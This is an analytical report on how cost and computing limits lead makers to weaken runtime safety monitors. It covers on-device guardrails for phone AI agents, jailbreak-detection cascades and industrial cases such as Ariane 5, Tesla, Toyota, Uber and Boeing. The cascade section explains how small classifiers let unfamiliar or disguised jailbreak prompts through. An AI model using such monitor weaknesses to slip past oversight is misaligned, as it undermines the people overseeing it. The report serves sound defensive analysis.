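| MobileGrail, 2B | 4-bit, without reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 14.3% | 4.70 s | 3.67 GiB |
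| MobileGrail, 1.6B | Full precision, with reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 16.2% | Not run on the phone | Not run on the phone |
| MobileGrail, 1.6B | 4-bit, without reinforcement learning | Not reported | Not reported | 5.64 s | 1.10 GiB |

(2B and 1.6B mean 2 billion and 1.6 billion parameters. A GiB is the binary gigabyte in which makers sell working memory.)

Compression lowered the 2B model's detection rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. Most of the gap between it and the cloud model existed before compression. A maker who switches from the cloud model to the one on the phone will miss more than one in four harmful actions instead of about one in twenty, and will block nearly twice as many harmless tasks.

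The written record was well worth the time it took. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired 35 harmful actions with similar harmless ones and counted how often the guardrail blocked the harmful action and allowed the harmless one. It did both for 22 pairs with the full record, but for only 7 without the part that tracks what the user authorised. If a maker shortened the record to save time, the phone would still have a guardrail, but one that would often fail to tell an authorised payment from a fraudulent one.

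On a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a chip for expensive phones, each check adds nearly five seconds per action, or about 100 seconds to a task of 20 actions. The measurements don't include energy, but if the chip draws 5 watts during a check, each check would use about 25 joules. A typical phone battery holds about 70,000 joules, so 100 checks would use 3% to 4% of a charge. Someone who uses the agent a few times a day would barely notice this, though someone who uses it constantly would.

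Zhang and colleagues also found a benefit that customers could see. When their 2B model trained with reinforcement learning guarded a larger agent on 110 tasks from another benchmark, fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3 and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. When the guardrail blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation of the problem, and the agent can return to the user's task.

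This is good evidence that a monitor can improve a product, but it comes from one agent on one benchmark full of attacks. The agent has 27 billion parameters, which would take up about 13.5 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits each, so few phones could run both the agent and the monitor. A stronger agent, GPT-6-Luna, completed 67 tasks with no guardrail, and 2 attacks on it succeeded, so a maker could reasonably prefer to spend its money on a better agent.

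### Sharing a busy processor

A monitor that runs well on an idle computer may not when other software is busy. Khemani, Leri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RAMS*, using a program that switches between three sizes of a network for finding objects in camera images. Ten times a second, the program calculates a score for how busy the device is. Processor load counts for half of the score, memory for a quarter, and temperature and battery charge for the rest. As the score rises, the program switches to a smaller network.

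On 1,500 street images, the largest network found 59.0% of the pedestrians and cyclists, the middle one 41.2% and the smallest 24.2%. These are off-the-shelf networks, and a car maker's own should do much better. The pattern is still worrying, because a device that switches from the largest network to the smallest loses more than half of its detections.

RAMS tries to limit the damage by keeping a larger network for half a second after it sees a person. But if the smallest network is already running, it has to see the person first. It found nobody in 55.3% of the images that contained someone. (The paper's summary puts this at 76% of images, but that is the share of individual people missed.)

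The protection also slows RAMS down. On a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, it averaged 13 milliseconds per image in a heavy-load test where it often kept a larger network because people were present. In another heavy-load test, where it used the smallest network 99% of the time, it averaged 3.4 milliseconds.

On that computer, always running the largest network took 18.9 milliseconds under heavy load. This would fit within the cart's 50-millisecond limit if the other software left enough time, so switching to a smaller network would be a choice about priorities. On a laptop processor, the largest network was too slow for that limit, taking 448 milliseconds when the processor was idle and potentially more than 1,500 under load.

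RAMS manages the vision network, but a second network monitoring the first would face the same trade-off. The monitor's maker could truthfully say that it never switches off, even though it misses far more errors when the computer is busy.

A maker could avoid the competition by adding a processor. In lockstep, two processor cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares the results. This adds almost no delay, but the maker pays for two cores, and powers both, to get the work of one. Car makers accept this largely because lockstep helps them meet the diagnostic coverage that safety standards require for hardware faults. Lockstep can't catch an AI's mistakes, because both cores will calculate the same wrong answer.

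A second processor running different software could catch some of the AI's mistakes. Moller and colleagues note growing interest in small supervisors as a cheaper alternative to duplicating all the software. A maker may also later want to use the spare capacity of a full second processor for features, as reportedly happened at Tesla.

### What the memory costs

Until recently, memory was cheap enough that a guardrail's few gigabytes might not have mattered much. In 2026, the construction of AI data centres caused a shortage. The technology news site Wccftech reported that phone memory had already tripled in price since early 2025, to about $10 a gigabyte, and would reach $19.30 to $19.80 in the second quarter of 2026, assuming a quarterly rise of 93% to 98%. *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026) reports that the market research firm TrendForce later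 expected a rise of 78% to 83% for the newest type, which would bring the price to about $18. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) then projected a further rise of 8% to 13% in the third quarter.

These figures imply a memory price of around $20 a gigabyte in the third quarter of 2026. The 2B version of MobileGrail therefore uses about $73 worth of memory in each phone, and the 1.6B version about $22. At early 2025 prices, the same memory would have cost about $12 and $4.

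The maker's cost depends on the phone. If an expensive phone has 4 gigabytes to spare, the guardrail costs nothing extra, although other apps can't use that memory while it runs. Makers buy memory in fixed sizes, so a maker that has to move from 8 gigabytes to 12 pays about $80. The 2B guardrail doesn't fit on an entry-level phone with 4 gigabytes. In the tests, total memory use across the device peaked at 5.83 GiB.

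Makers of cheap phones have very little room for such a cost. The research firm Omdia found that memory made up 59% of the cost of parts in phones under $400 in the first quarter of 2026, up from 32% two quarters earlier (Rao, 2026, *Thanks, AI companies*). In phones under $100 it was 64%. By late August, IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) put memory prices nearly 300% above the previous year's.

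Tom's Hardware's *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* describes makers of more expensive phones choosing older screen technology to save $3 to $5 per phone. Memory for the larger guardrail would cost $73, at least 14 times what they save. According to the article, demand disappears when a $150 phone suddenly costs $220, an increase slightly less than the cost of the guardrail's memory.

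The compressed 2B model catches 71.4% of harmful actions. Under the break-even condition, a maker that cares only about money would spend $73 per phone on this model only if it expected to lose more than about $102 per phone itself from harmful actions. A phone maker seems unlikely to expect losses that large unless it had to refund fraudulent payments. For the maker of a premium phone with spare memory, the break-even loss is close to zero.

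Omdia's *Global smartphones priced below $400 will decline by 22%* describes makers responding to the shortage by cutting or freezing the memory in cheaper phones while they continue to upgrade expensive ones. Even Apple has reportedly accepted sharply higher memory prices from Samsung for early 2027, though it limited the price rise on the iPhone 18 Pro to $100 and is absorbing part of the cost, according to Li (2026) in *Apple reportedly accepts Samsung's 1Q27 memory hike*. Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, reports projections that memory prices will keep climbing through 2027. If they do, on-device guardrails are likely to remain a feature of expensive phones for some time.

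The same $73 of memory would be about half the price of a $150 phone but only 0.3% of the price of a $25,000 car. Even if memory suitable for vehicles cost twice as much, the share would stay below 1%. A car maker is more likely to run short of processing time on a computer it has already designed, and spending more would not fix that shortage in cars it has already sold.

### Cheaper ways to check

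A maker who can't check everything can check a sample. This works fairly well for dangers that last, such as someone standing in a cart's path for two seconds, but badly for harm that happens in a single step. A guardrail that checks one action in five at random will miss, on average, at least 80% of fraudulent payments, however accurate it is.

Checking only the actions that matter, such as paying, sending or deleting, seems better than checking every step, but the system must first identify those actions. Zhang and colleagues found that small models lack the knowledge to tell whether a "Send" button sends money at once or only opens a confirmation page. A guardrail that skips ordinary steps may also miss evidence it needs later, such as the recipient's number in the WhatsApp message.

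In a cascade, a monitor that needs little computing power checks every input and passes only the doubtful ones to a second monitor that needs more. Suppose the second monitor uses 50 times as much computing power per check as the first, and a fifth of the inputs reach it. The average use per input is then 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11 units, instead of 50 if the second monitor checked every input.

Majhi and colleagues built a cascade for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a language model break its safety rules. The cascade starts with a simple text filter, followed by a small classifier that mostly counts words and letter patterns, and then a neural network on a graphics processor. The small classifier was enough for 80% of prompts of familiar kinds, with little loss of accuracy, and the cascade cost as little as a fifth as much as running the network on every prompt.

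The small classifier labeled 72% of unfamiliar attacks harmless with high confidence, so the cascade never passed them to the neural network. A cascade depends on the small classifier having low confidence on inputs it is likely to misclassify. However, when attackers disguised familiar prompts with misspellings and invisible characters, one of the small classifiers clearly outperformed a neural network with 2 billion parameters.

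Cascades save processing time and battery, but not necessarily memory. The device must either keep the more demanding monitor in memory or load it from storage just when something suspicious is happening. This makes cascades less useful on a cheap phone in 2026, where memory matters more than processing time or battery.

Moving the check to a server saves memory on the phone. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 2Q26* says that high prices are forcing phone brands to use less memory in their software and to strengthen their cloud services, so brands already have a reason to make this move. The server may also provide the better monitor for a phone agent. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 95.5% of harmful actions and took 5.11 seconds including the network delay, about as long as the guardrail on the phone, but another cloud model, Kimi-K2.6, took 25 seconds.

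The user loses privacy, because the server receives every screen the guardrail checks, including messages, payments and medical records. The maker replaces a one-off cost with a running one. If each check costs a tenth of a cent (an invented price) and the agent takes 50 actions a day, the maker pays about $18 a year, or $73 over four years, the same as the memory costs. But the maker pays only for customers who use the agent, and can spread the cost over the life of the phone or charge a subscription.

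A phone agent can usually wait for the server, because nothing happens until the phone carries out the action. The maker has to decide whether the agent stops working or carries on unchecked if the connection fails. The cart's collision check has to run on the cart itself, because a wireless connection can easily drop for longer than the 250 milliseconds the cart has to start braking.

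## Checks dropped because the computer was full

Makers seldom publish their reasons for leaving out a check, so it is hard to find cases where one was dropped because the computer was too full. The best-documented case involves a rocket from 1996, which ran ordinary software, not AI. The other involves the driving computer in about four million Teslas, which does run AI, but the evidence is weaker.

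### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to two inertial reference units, which measure where the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the main computer would switch to the other if the active one failed.

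The units' software, which came mostly from Ariane 4, converted certain numbers from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one that cannot hold anything above 32,767, so a larger number caused an error. Engineers could protect a conversion by adding instructions, which amount to a very small monitor. They analysed every operation that could cause such an error, found seven variables at risk and protected four. The Board heard that the engineers had not protected all seven because the unit's computer had a maximum workload target of 80%.

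The target explains why some variables were left unprotected. The engineers chose these three because they had reasoned that each was either physically limited or far below the danger level. They were wrong about one, the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. That speed builds up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables. The Board also found no justification in the source code for leaving the three unprotected, and thought the amount of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

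The mistake resembles the one with the delivery cart, whose monitor became too slow once another team raised the top speed. The conversion never failed on Ariane 4, because that rocket could not gain enough horizontal speed while the function was running.

On Ariane 5, the horizontal bias passed the limit about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a turn that hadn't happened. The rocket swung more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel and disintegrated. A standby unit helps when a part breaks at random, but two units running the same program will both fail if they receive the same number and the program can't handle it.

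The computer was probably not too full. The project had set the 80% target itself, to leave a fifth of the capacity free. The Board's public report gives no figure for how much capacity three more protections would have used, but comparing a number with a limit usually takes only a few instructions.

The error also arose in a function that Ariane 5 did not need in flight. It aligns the unit before launch, and its results mean nothing after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the launch crew could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the project kept the function to avoid changing the software. Switching it off at lift-off would have prevented the accident without taking any processor time, though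 it might not have eased the workload problem, since the computer may have been busiest before launch.

The specification required the unit to respond to an error like this by reporting it, storing the details and shutting down its processor. The Board considered the shutdown the fatal decision. The faulty number had no use in flight, so the unit could have ignored it and continued to supply good measurements. The designers had assumed that an error meant a broken part and that a healthy standby unit would take over.

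According to the Board, ground tests with the real units could also have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include these units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software imitations instead.

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists all fourteen recommendations, which include switching off functions that a flight does not need, keeping sensors sending their best estimates after an error, and having outside reviewers examine the substance of arguments. It does not recommend a faster computer or a higher workload limit. The workload target forced the engineers to choose which variables to protect, but with the right trajectory data they could probably have met the target and still chosen safely.

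### Tesla's second processor

Tesla introduced Hardware 3 in 2019 to run its driver-assistance software, including Full Self-Driving (FSD). The computer has two processing nodes, each with its own chip, memory, storage and power supply. According to VentureBeat, Tesla's Pete Bannon said that each node worked out its own driving plan and that the car acted if the two plans agreed. Elon Musk added, "Any part of this could fail, and the car will keep driving."

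This works roughly like lockstep, but it compares whole driving plans instead of single instructions. Like lockstep, it can reveal a damaged chip or corrupted memory, but probably not a pedestrian that the AI has missed. When Tesla's engineers presented the chip at a conference, someone asked what happened if the nodes disagreed. The engineers replied that the computer handled so many frames that dropping one had no effect on performance (Cutress, 2019, *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*).

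Tesla paid for the second node although power and space were tight. The computer had to fit behind the glovebox of older cars, where cooling was limited, and draw less than 100 watts. McLellan (2019), in *HOT CHIPS*, says one design goal was to keep parts cheap enough to allow redundancy. The two chips together drew 72 watts, and the new computer cost 20% less than the old one. Tesla's choice is evidence against the simplest form of the argument, that a maker short of resources never includes the check. But Tesla was promising cars that would drive with nobody watching, and a backup is part of what customers buy in such a car.

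The design also let Tesla change how it used the two chips. When someone at the conference asked whether the chips shared the work, the engineers said they had designed the pair mainly for safety, but the software team could use them either way.

Most of the public evidence about what the software team then did comes from one outside researcher, who posts as "green" and studies the code in Tesla's updates. Teslarati's *Tesla starts activating HW3's Autopilot Dual Redundancy in latest update* describes green's 2019 finding that the second node, which had previously sat idle in a loop, now started a full copy of the Autopilot software. This suggests that Tesla was switching the backup on, but does not establish that the nodes compared their plans or that one could take over from the other while the car was moving. Teslarati noted that Tesla had not given full details.

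Green later reported that Tesla was running new neural networks on the second node from late 2023, according to Electrek's *Tesla needs to come clean about HW3*. If either node failed, the car could still display its surroundings, but FSD would no longer drive. Either Tesla removed a working backup with a software update, or customers had only ever had the hardware for one.

Tesla owners who follow green's work disagree about the date and the reason. Some say the software was already using part of the second node in mid-2020. The dates may refer to different stages, if the software used the second node a little at first and ran whole networks on it later. Some owners thought this was a temporary result of inefficient software, and that Tesla would restore the backup once it had made the networks smaller. Another suggestion was that the second node was collecting examples for training. Code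 can show which programs start on which node, but not why Tesla put them there.

Tesla's own statements are some evidence of a capacity shortage, although they don't mention the backup. For years, Musk assured owners that cars built since 2019 had the hardware to drive themselves. In April 2026, he told investors that the computers in cars built before 2024 lacked the memory for full autonomy. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* estimates that this affects 3.5 million vehicles.

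On 3 December 2026, Musk gave shareholders a more specific explanation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). He said Hardware 3 has only about an eighth of its successor's effective memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory), although Tesla had intended it to have about a third. He blamed a component designed by another company and compared the shortfall to a hardware defect, but did not name the company or say when Tesla found the problem. IT之家 calculates that Hardware 3's real bandwidth is about 28 gigabytes per second, compared with the 68 that Tesla advertised in 2019.

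A fault like this could use up a computer's capacity early. Each of the chip's neural network accelerators has 32 megabytes of fast memory, so small networks rarely need the slower main memory, but larger ones do. If a network has to read 1 gigabyte from main memory for each image, the read takes 15 milliseconds at 68 gigabytes per second and 36 milliseconds at 28 gigabytes per second. The chip spends much of the extra time waiting for data. Because each node has its own memory, spreading the networks over both nodes roughly doubles the bandwidth available to them. This would have been a good reason to use the second node, but Musk did not link its use to the fault.

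### The driver as the backup

Tesla can reply that the driver is already the backup in a supervised system. Electrek reports that FSD buyers must agree to a statement that its features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous".

This reply is better than it may seem. Suppose a node fails once in a million hours of driving (an invented figure) and the car averages 30 miles per hour, which makes one failure every 30 million miles. Crowdsourced figures that Electrek quotes from around the time of its article put critical disengagements, when the software stops driving or the driver has to step in, only about 122 miles apart. The driver would be covering for the AI's mistakes about 250,000 times as often as for a dead node. If the networks on the second node made the software even slightly better at driving, giving up the backup may have made Tesla's cars safer.

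The reply holds only if the driver reacts in time. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres while a driver who needs two seconds takes over, and on a bend it may have left its lane by then. The reply is also weaker if the maker relaxes its monitoring of the driver.

On the Tesla Motors Club forum, DanCar and other members debated whether a car needs a second computer at Level 3, where the car drives itself and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. Some argued that a car can't stop safely if its only computer fails. Others replied that the definition of Level 3 allows the system to hand control back to the driver after a failure. The definition may well allow this, but something still has to steer until the driver responds, and the failed computer can't. A small program that can hold the lane and brake might be enough, without a full copy of the driving software,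 provided it is already running on hardware that still works.

Tesla admitted in 2026 that cars with Hardware 3 will not drive unsupervised unless it replaces their computers, so the driver remains the backup. That makes the loss of the second node less dangerous, but it doesn't help owners who paid thousands of dollars for autonomy.

Newer cars are a more serious concern. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026, Tesla promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars the following year. Electrek reported that when green examined the next computer, Hardware 4, the board looked mostly symmetrical, with identical power connections on each side, but cutting power to one side still shut down the network. If Tesla fills both halves of that computer too, a car with no attentive driver may have no backup.

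More capacity may not prevent this for long, because a car's software keeps growing after the sale. Tesla now gives Hardware 3 cars a cut-down version of its latest software, V14 Lite, and some owners report that it has heated their computers to 102°C, according to InsideEVs. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla has also reduced the planned memory of its next chips so that it can build more Optimus robots, though Musk expects a negligible effect on performance.

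Restoring a backup to a car already on the road is expensive. Axios quotes an analyst's figure of $3,000 to $5,000 per car to replace the computer, cameras and wiring. Tesla also offers a discount to owners who trade in their car, and WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports that Musk suggested such a discount again in December. Koopman, the embedded-software specialist, told Axios that every privately owned autonomous car will eventually have this problem, because cars stay on the road for a decade or two after their computers become obsolete.

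### What the two cases have in common

In place of the check, the Ariane engineers relied on a margin they thought physics guaranteed, and Tesla could rely on the driver. People may find it easier to drop a check when the computer is full if another safeguard seems to cover the same danger. But the Ariane margin did not exist, and Tesla's safeguard depends on how closely the driver is paying attention.

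The makers also caused part of the shortage. Ariane 5 ran a function it did not need, and Tesla kept adding networks to a computer it had already sold. A memory defect made Tesla's problem worse, but the company still chose how to use the bandwidth it had.

We can't tell from two cases how often this happens. The public knows about Ariane because the rocket exploded and investigators could read the code, and about Tesla because one researcher takes its software apart. A team that cut a feature instead of a check when its processor was full would probably have left no public record. The Tesla case also doesn't establish harm, since neither green's findings nor Electrek's article identifies a crash that the second node would have prevented.

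The missing protections in these two cases dealt with an oversized number and a failed chip, faults that engineers understand well and know how to check for. Neither maker removed a monitor that judged an AI's decisions. Monitors for AI perception are harder to evaluate and often need more computing power, so they may be easier to drop, but these cases are not direct evidence of that.

### Chips that let the buyer choose

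Companies that buy ordinary processors can make the same trade that Tesla apparently made. Some chips have pairs of cores that can either run in lockstep, doing the same work so that the chip can compare their results, or work independently. Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, calls its version Split-Lock. Cores working independently can do up to twice as much, but nothing compares their results. The device maker chooses the mode with a setting, usually when the device starts up, and needs no new parts.

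Splitting the cores does not always reduce oversight. With the owner-following feature, the delivery cart's networks needed 3 milliseconds more per image than the processor could provide. If that processor was a pair of cores in lockstep, splitting them would provide 100 milliseconds of processor time per image. Steering and following could run on one core and the check on the other. The maker would lose a check on the hardware but could keep the check on the AI, which probably makes dangerous mistakes far more often than the hardware does. The second core would have 40 milliseconds left over, which the maker might fill with features.

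Chip makers have a legitimate reason to offer the choice, because they can sell the same chip for a car's brakes and for its entertainment screen, and larger production runs make lockstep cheaper for the products that need it. A design can also keep lockstep just where it matters most. Tesmanian reports that a teardown of Hardware 3 found one lockstep processor beside the two main chips, so Tesla may have reserved permanent checking for a small part of the computer.

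Error-correcting memory is a similar option. Radiation or electrical noise occasionally flips a stored bit. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Most flips in a large neural network make no noticeable difference, because the network has millions of other values. But a flip in a monitor's threshold could stop the monitor from ever raising an alarm.

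The check bits for error correction need an eighth more memory. At the 2026 price of about $20 a gigabyte, protecting 4 gigabytes adds about $10. Some chips can instead store the check bits in the device's existing memory. This takes up about a ninth of the capacity and some of the bandwidth, so on a computer like Hardware 3 it would compete directly with the driving networks. A maker can recover that capacity and bandwidth by switching error correction off, or can design the computer without error correction, as Toyota did with an engine computer.

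A data sheet lists lockstep and error correction even if the maker has not switched them on. An inspector therefore has to check the settings in the finished product, and again after any update that could change them.

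## Safety features cut or left out to save money

To attribute an injury to cost-cutting on safety, we need evidence that a monitor was absent or weakened, documents showing that cost was the reason, and evidence that the gap contributed to the harm. The best-known cases involve a Toyota car, a Boeing airliner and an Uber test vehicle, the only one of the three that ran AI. All three had serious gaps in their runtime oversight, but the evidence that money was the reason is much weaker.

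### The Toyota Camry's throttle

The throttle is the valve that lets air into an engine and so controls its power. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a motor and a small computer. If that computer opened the throttle by mistake, the car would speed up by itself.

About 3,000 Toyota owners reported unintended acceleration between 2000 and 2010, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA whether the electronics could be the cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes a search of more than 280,000 lines of software and tests on six cars whose owners had complained. The engineers found two ways the electronics could in theory open the throttle without leaving an error code, but no proof that either had caused the reported events.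 Complaints rose with publicity, but did not consistently rise when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. NASA concluded that the electronics were unlikely to have caused the large throttle openings, but did not rule this out.

In 2013, an Oklahoma jury blamed a 2005 Camry's electronics for a fatal crash. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) recounts the trial, known as Bookout. Koopman, who also wrote the advice on watchdogs described earlier, testified for the plaintiffs. Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The plaintiffs pointed to 150 feet of skid marks, which suggested that the driver had braked while the throttle was open. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before jurors could consider punitive damages.

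Another of the plaintiffs' experts, Michael Barr, led a team that studied Toyota's source code over about 18 months. His *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* describes 24 tasks that should all run continuously. One of them, Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran all five fail-safe modes that were supposed to limit the engine after a fault. If a flipped bit in memory stopped Task X, the driver lost control of the throttle and the fail-safes stopped too. In one test of such a failure, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

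A watchdog should have caught this. But Toyota had a hardware timer restart the watchdog's countdown, so the countdown could keep restarting after tasks had stopped. Koopman had warned about this mistake. The watchdog reset the computer when one particular task stopped, but not for any of the other 23. Other mechanisms responded when eight of those stopped, at least under some conditions, and the remaining 15 could stop without any response. Eight of those 15 only controlled the spark plugs, and NASA had found that ignition faults don't significantly increase engine power.

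A separate monitor chip could detect that Task X had stopped running, but only if the driver then pressed or released the brake. A driver who was already braking might have to lift their foot off the pedal completely, which few people would do in a car that was speeding up.

The 2005 Camry's main memory also had no error correction. NASA had assumed it did, apparently because Toyota had told it so, according to Koopman. NASA also believed the software kept spare copies of the variables that control the throttle, but Barr found it kept no spare copy of the throttle command itself.

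There is little evidence that Toyota did this to save money. Barr comments that it generally costs less to push a processor to its limits than to buy a faster one, and less to make memory chips without error correction, but these remarks describe the industry and don't quote Toyota's records. Ladkin (2013), a safety researcher, agreed in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* that error correction adds to the cost of each car, but was still very surprised that a system with such a critical function lacked it in 2005.

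Barr's best example of a missing check suggests that it was not left out to save money. The monitor chip could have reset the main computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. It already had the inputs, memory and processing time to do this, so Barr put the cost per car at $0.00. Barr mostly blames poor engineering, including the lack of a formal safety process, unreviewed code and too much reliance on suppliers.

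The $0.00 leaves out the engineers' time. If writing and testing the check had cost $1 million (an invented figure), that would have been about $2.30 for each of the roughly 430,000 Camrys built in a year. When engineers' time is counted, leaving out almost any check saves money, so the saving alone can't show why a maker left one out.

It is also unclear whether the gaps hurt anyone. Koopman estimates that one year's production of Camrys, each driven an hour a day, would have about 31 dangerous hardware faults a year in a single type of chip. The fail-safes would catch some of them. NASA put reports of unintended acceleration from all causes, including trapped floor mats, at about 1 per 100,000 vehicles a year. That is about four a year for the same number of cars. Many drivers never file a report, but the comparison suggests that if these faults happened as often as Koopman estimates, most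 of them did not make cars speed up noticeably.

Barr could not identify with certainty which fault had caused the Bookout crash, because restarting the car erased the evidence. Ladkin thought it would be just as hard for Toyota to prove that the defects had played no part. The jury only had to decide what was more likely than not. In another case about a 2005 Camry, a federal judge excluded testimony about a specific bug that the expert could have tested but hadn't, according to midpage's summary, *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013). The judge still let a jury consider whether the design was defective, partly because the car could not record its own failures.

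NASA's result is weaker than it looks, because the engineers assumed the car had protections that it lacked. But the pattern of complaints is still good evidence that electronics caused few, if any, of them.

The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NHTSA was considering a rule to require brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes. By 2010 the Toyota Camry had this feature. According to the testimony Ladkin summarises, Toyota put it in Task X, so a fault that stopped the task would also have disabled brake override.

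### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, delayed its own system's response to emergencies, and cut the number of human operators from two to one.

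Uber's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had programmed the car not to brake for the first second of an emergency. This gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over, although no alarm alerted the operator. If hard braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the car would brake hard. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

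The one-second delay probably made less difference than the limit Uber's software put on how quickly braking could build up, which was meant to avoid sudden jolts. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when it recognised the emergency. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking at once within this limit would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

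Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The maker of the delivery cart faces the same choice when it loosens its monitor's threshold. After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages, then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing improved software at no more than 25 mph, so the original worry may have been justified.

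The factory braking had different problems. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as those of the car, a Volvo XC90, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both issued them. Uber and Volvo solved both problems before testing resumed nine months later. With more time or money, Uber might therefore have been able to keep the factory braking from the start, but the NTSB does not report that cost was the reason it didn't.

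Uber's explanation for removing the second operator comes closest of the three to describing a shortage of resources. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded how the system behaved. Uber then made recording easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person. It said the change let it increase the number of test vehicles. The same staff could now run up to twice as many cars, but nobody else was in the car to notice if the operator stopped paying attention.

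In Tempe, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for about a third of the time the car was moving. A camera recorded this, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, so the camera kept a record without providing oversight. Uber later installed a system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

The gaps very likely contributed to the death. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that, with Volvo's own braking system, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed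 perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a test track, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushes the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Each aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used the reading from only one. In both crashes that sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

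A monitor comparing the two sensors would have been simple and required no new sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes intense pressure to compete with Airbus, cut costs and keep to schedule. That makes a financial motive plausible, but general pressure on a project doesn't explain a particular design decision. The project's chief engineer told the committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor. If so, he can't have chosen to leave out the comparison to save money, though someone below him might have.

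There is stronger evidence of a commercial motive in what Boeing told pilots about MCAS. Training is expensive for airlines, so an aircraft that needs little new training is easier to sell. A 2013 email describes a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, partly to avoid affecting pilot training. In March 2016, within hours of approving a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds, Boeing asked the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

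Boeing relied on pilots to correct any mistake MCAS made, but weakened that backup by withholding information they needed for the job. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

The aircraft was also supposed to have an alert that came on when the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard, but its software worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which fewer than 20% had. Boeing blamed its supplier for the error, though its own test in 2015 had failed to catch it. After finding the error in August 2017, Boeing postponed the repair until 2020 to coincide with a new version of the aircraft. It kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines that the alert didn't work. A year later, it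 gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working.

The original error seems to have been unintentional, but Boeing deliberately postponed the repair. The delay probably saved Boeing some work, though the committee doesn't cite a document that gives cost as the reason. The company maintained that the missing alert did not reduce safety, and neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert safety-critical.

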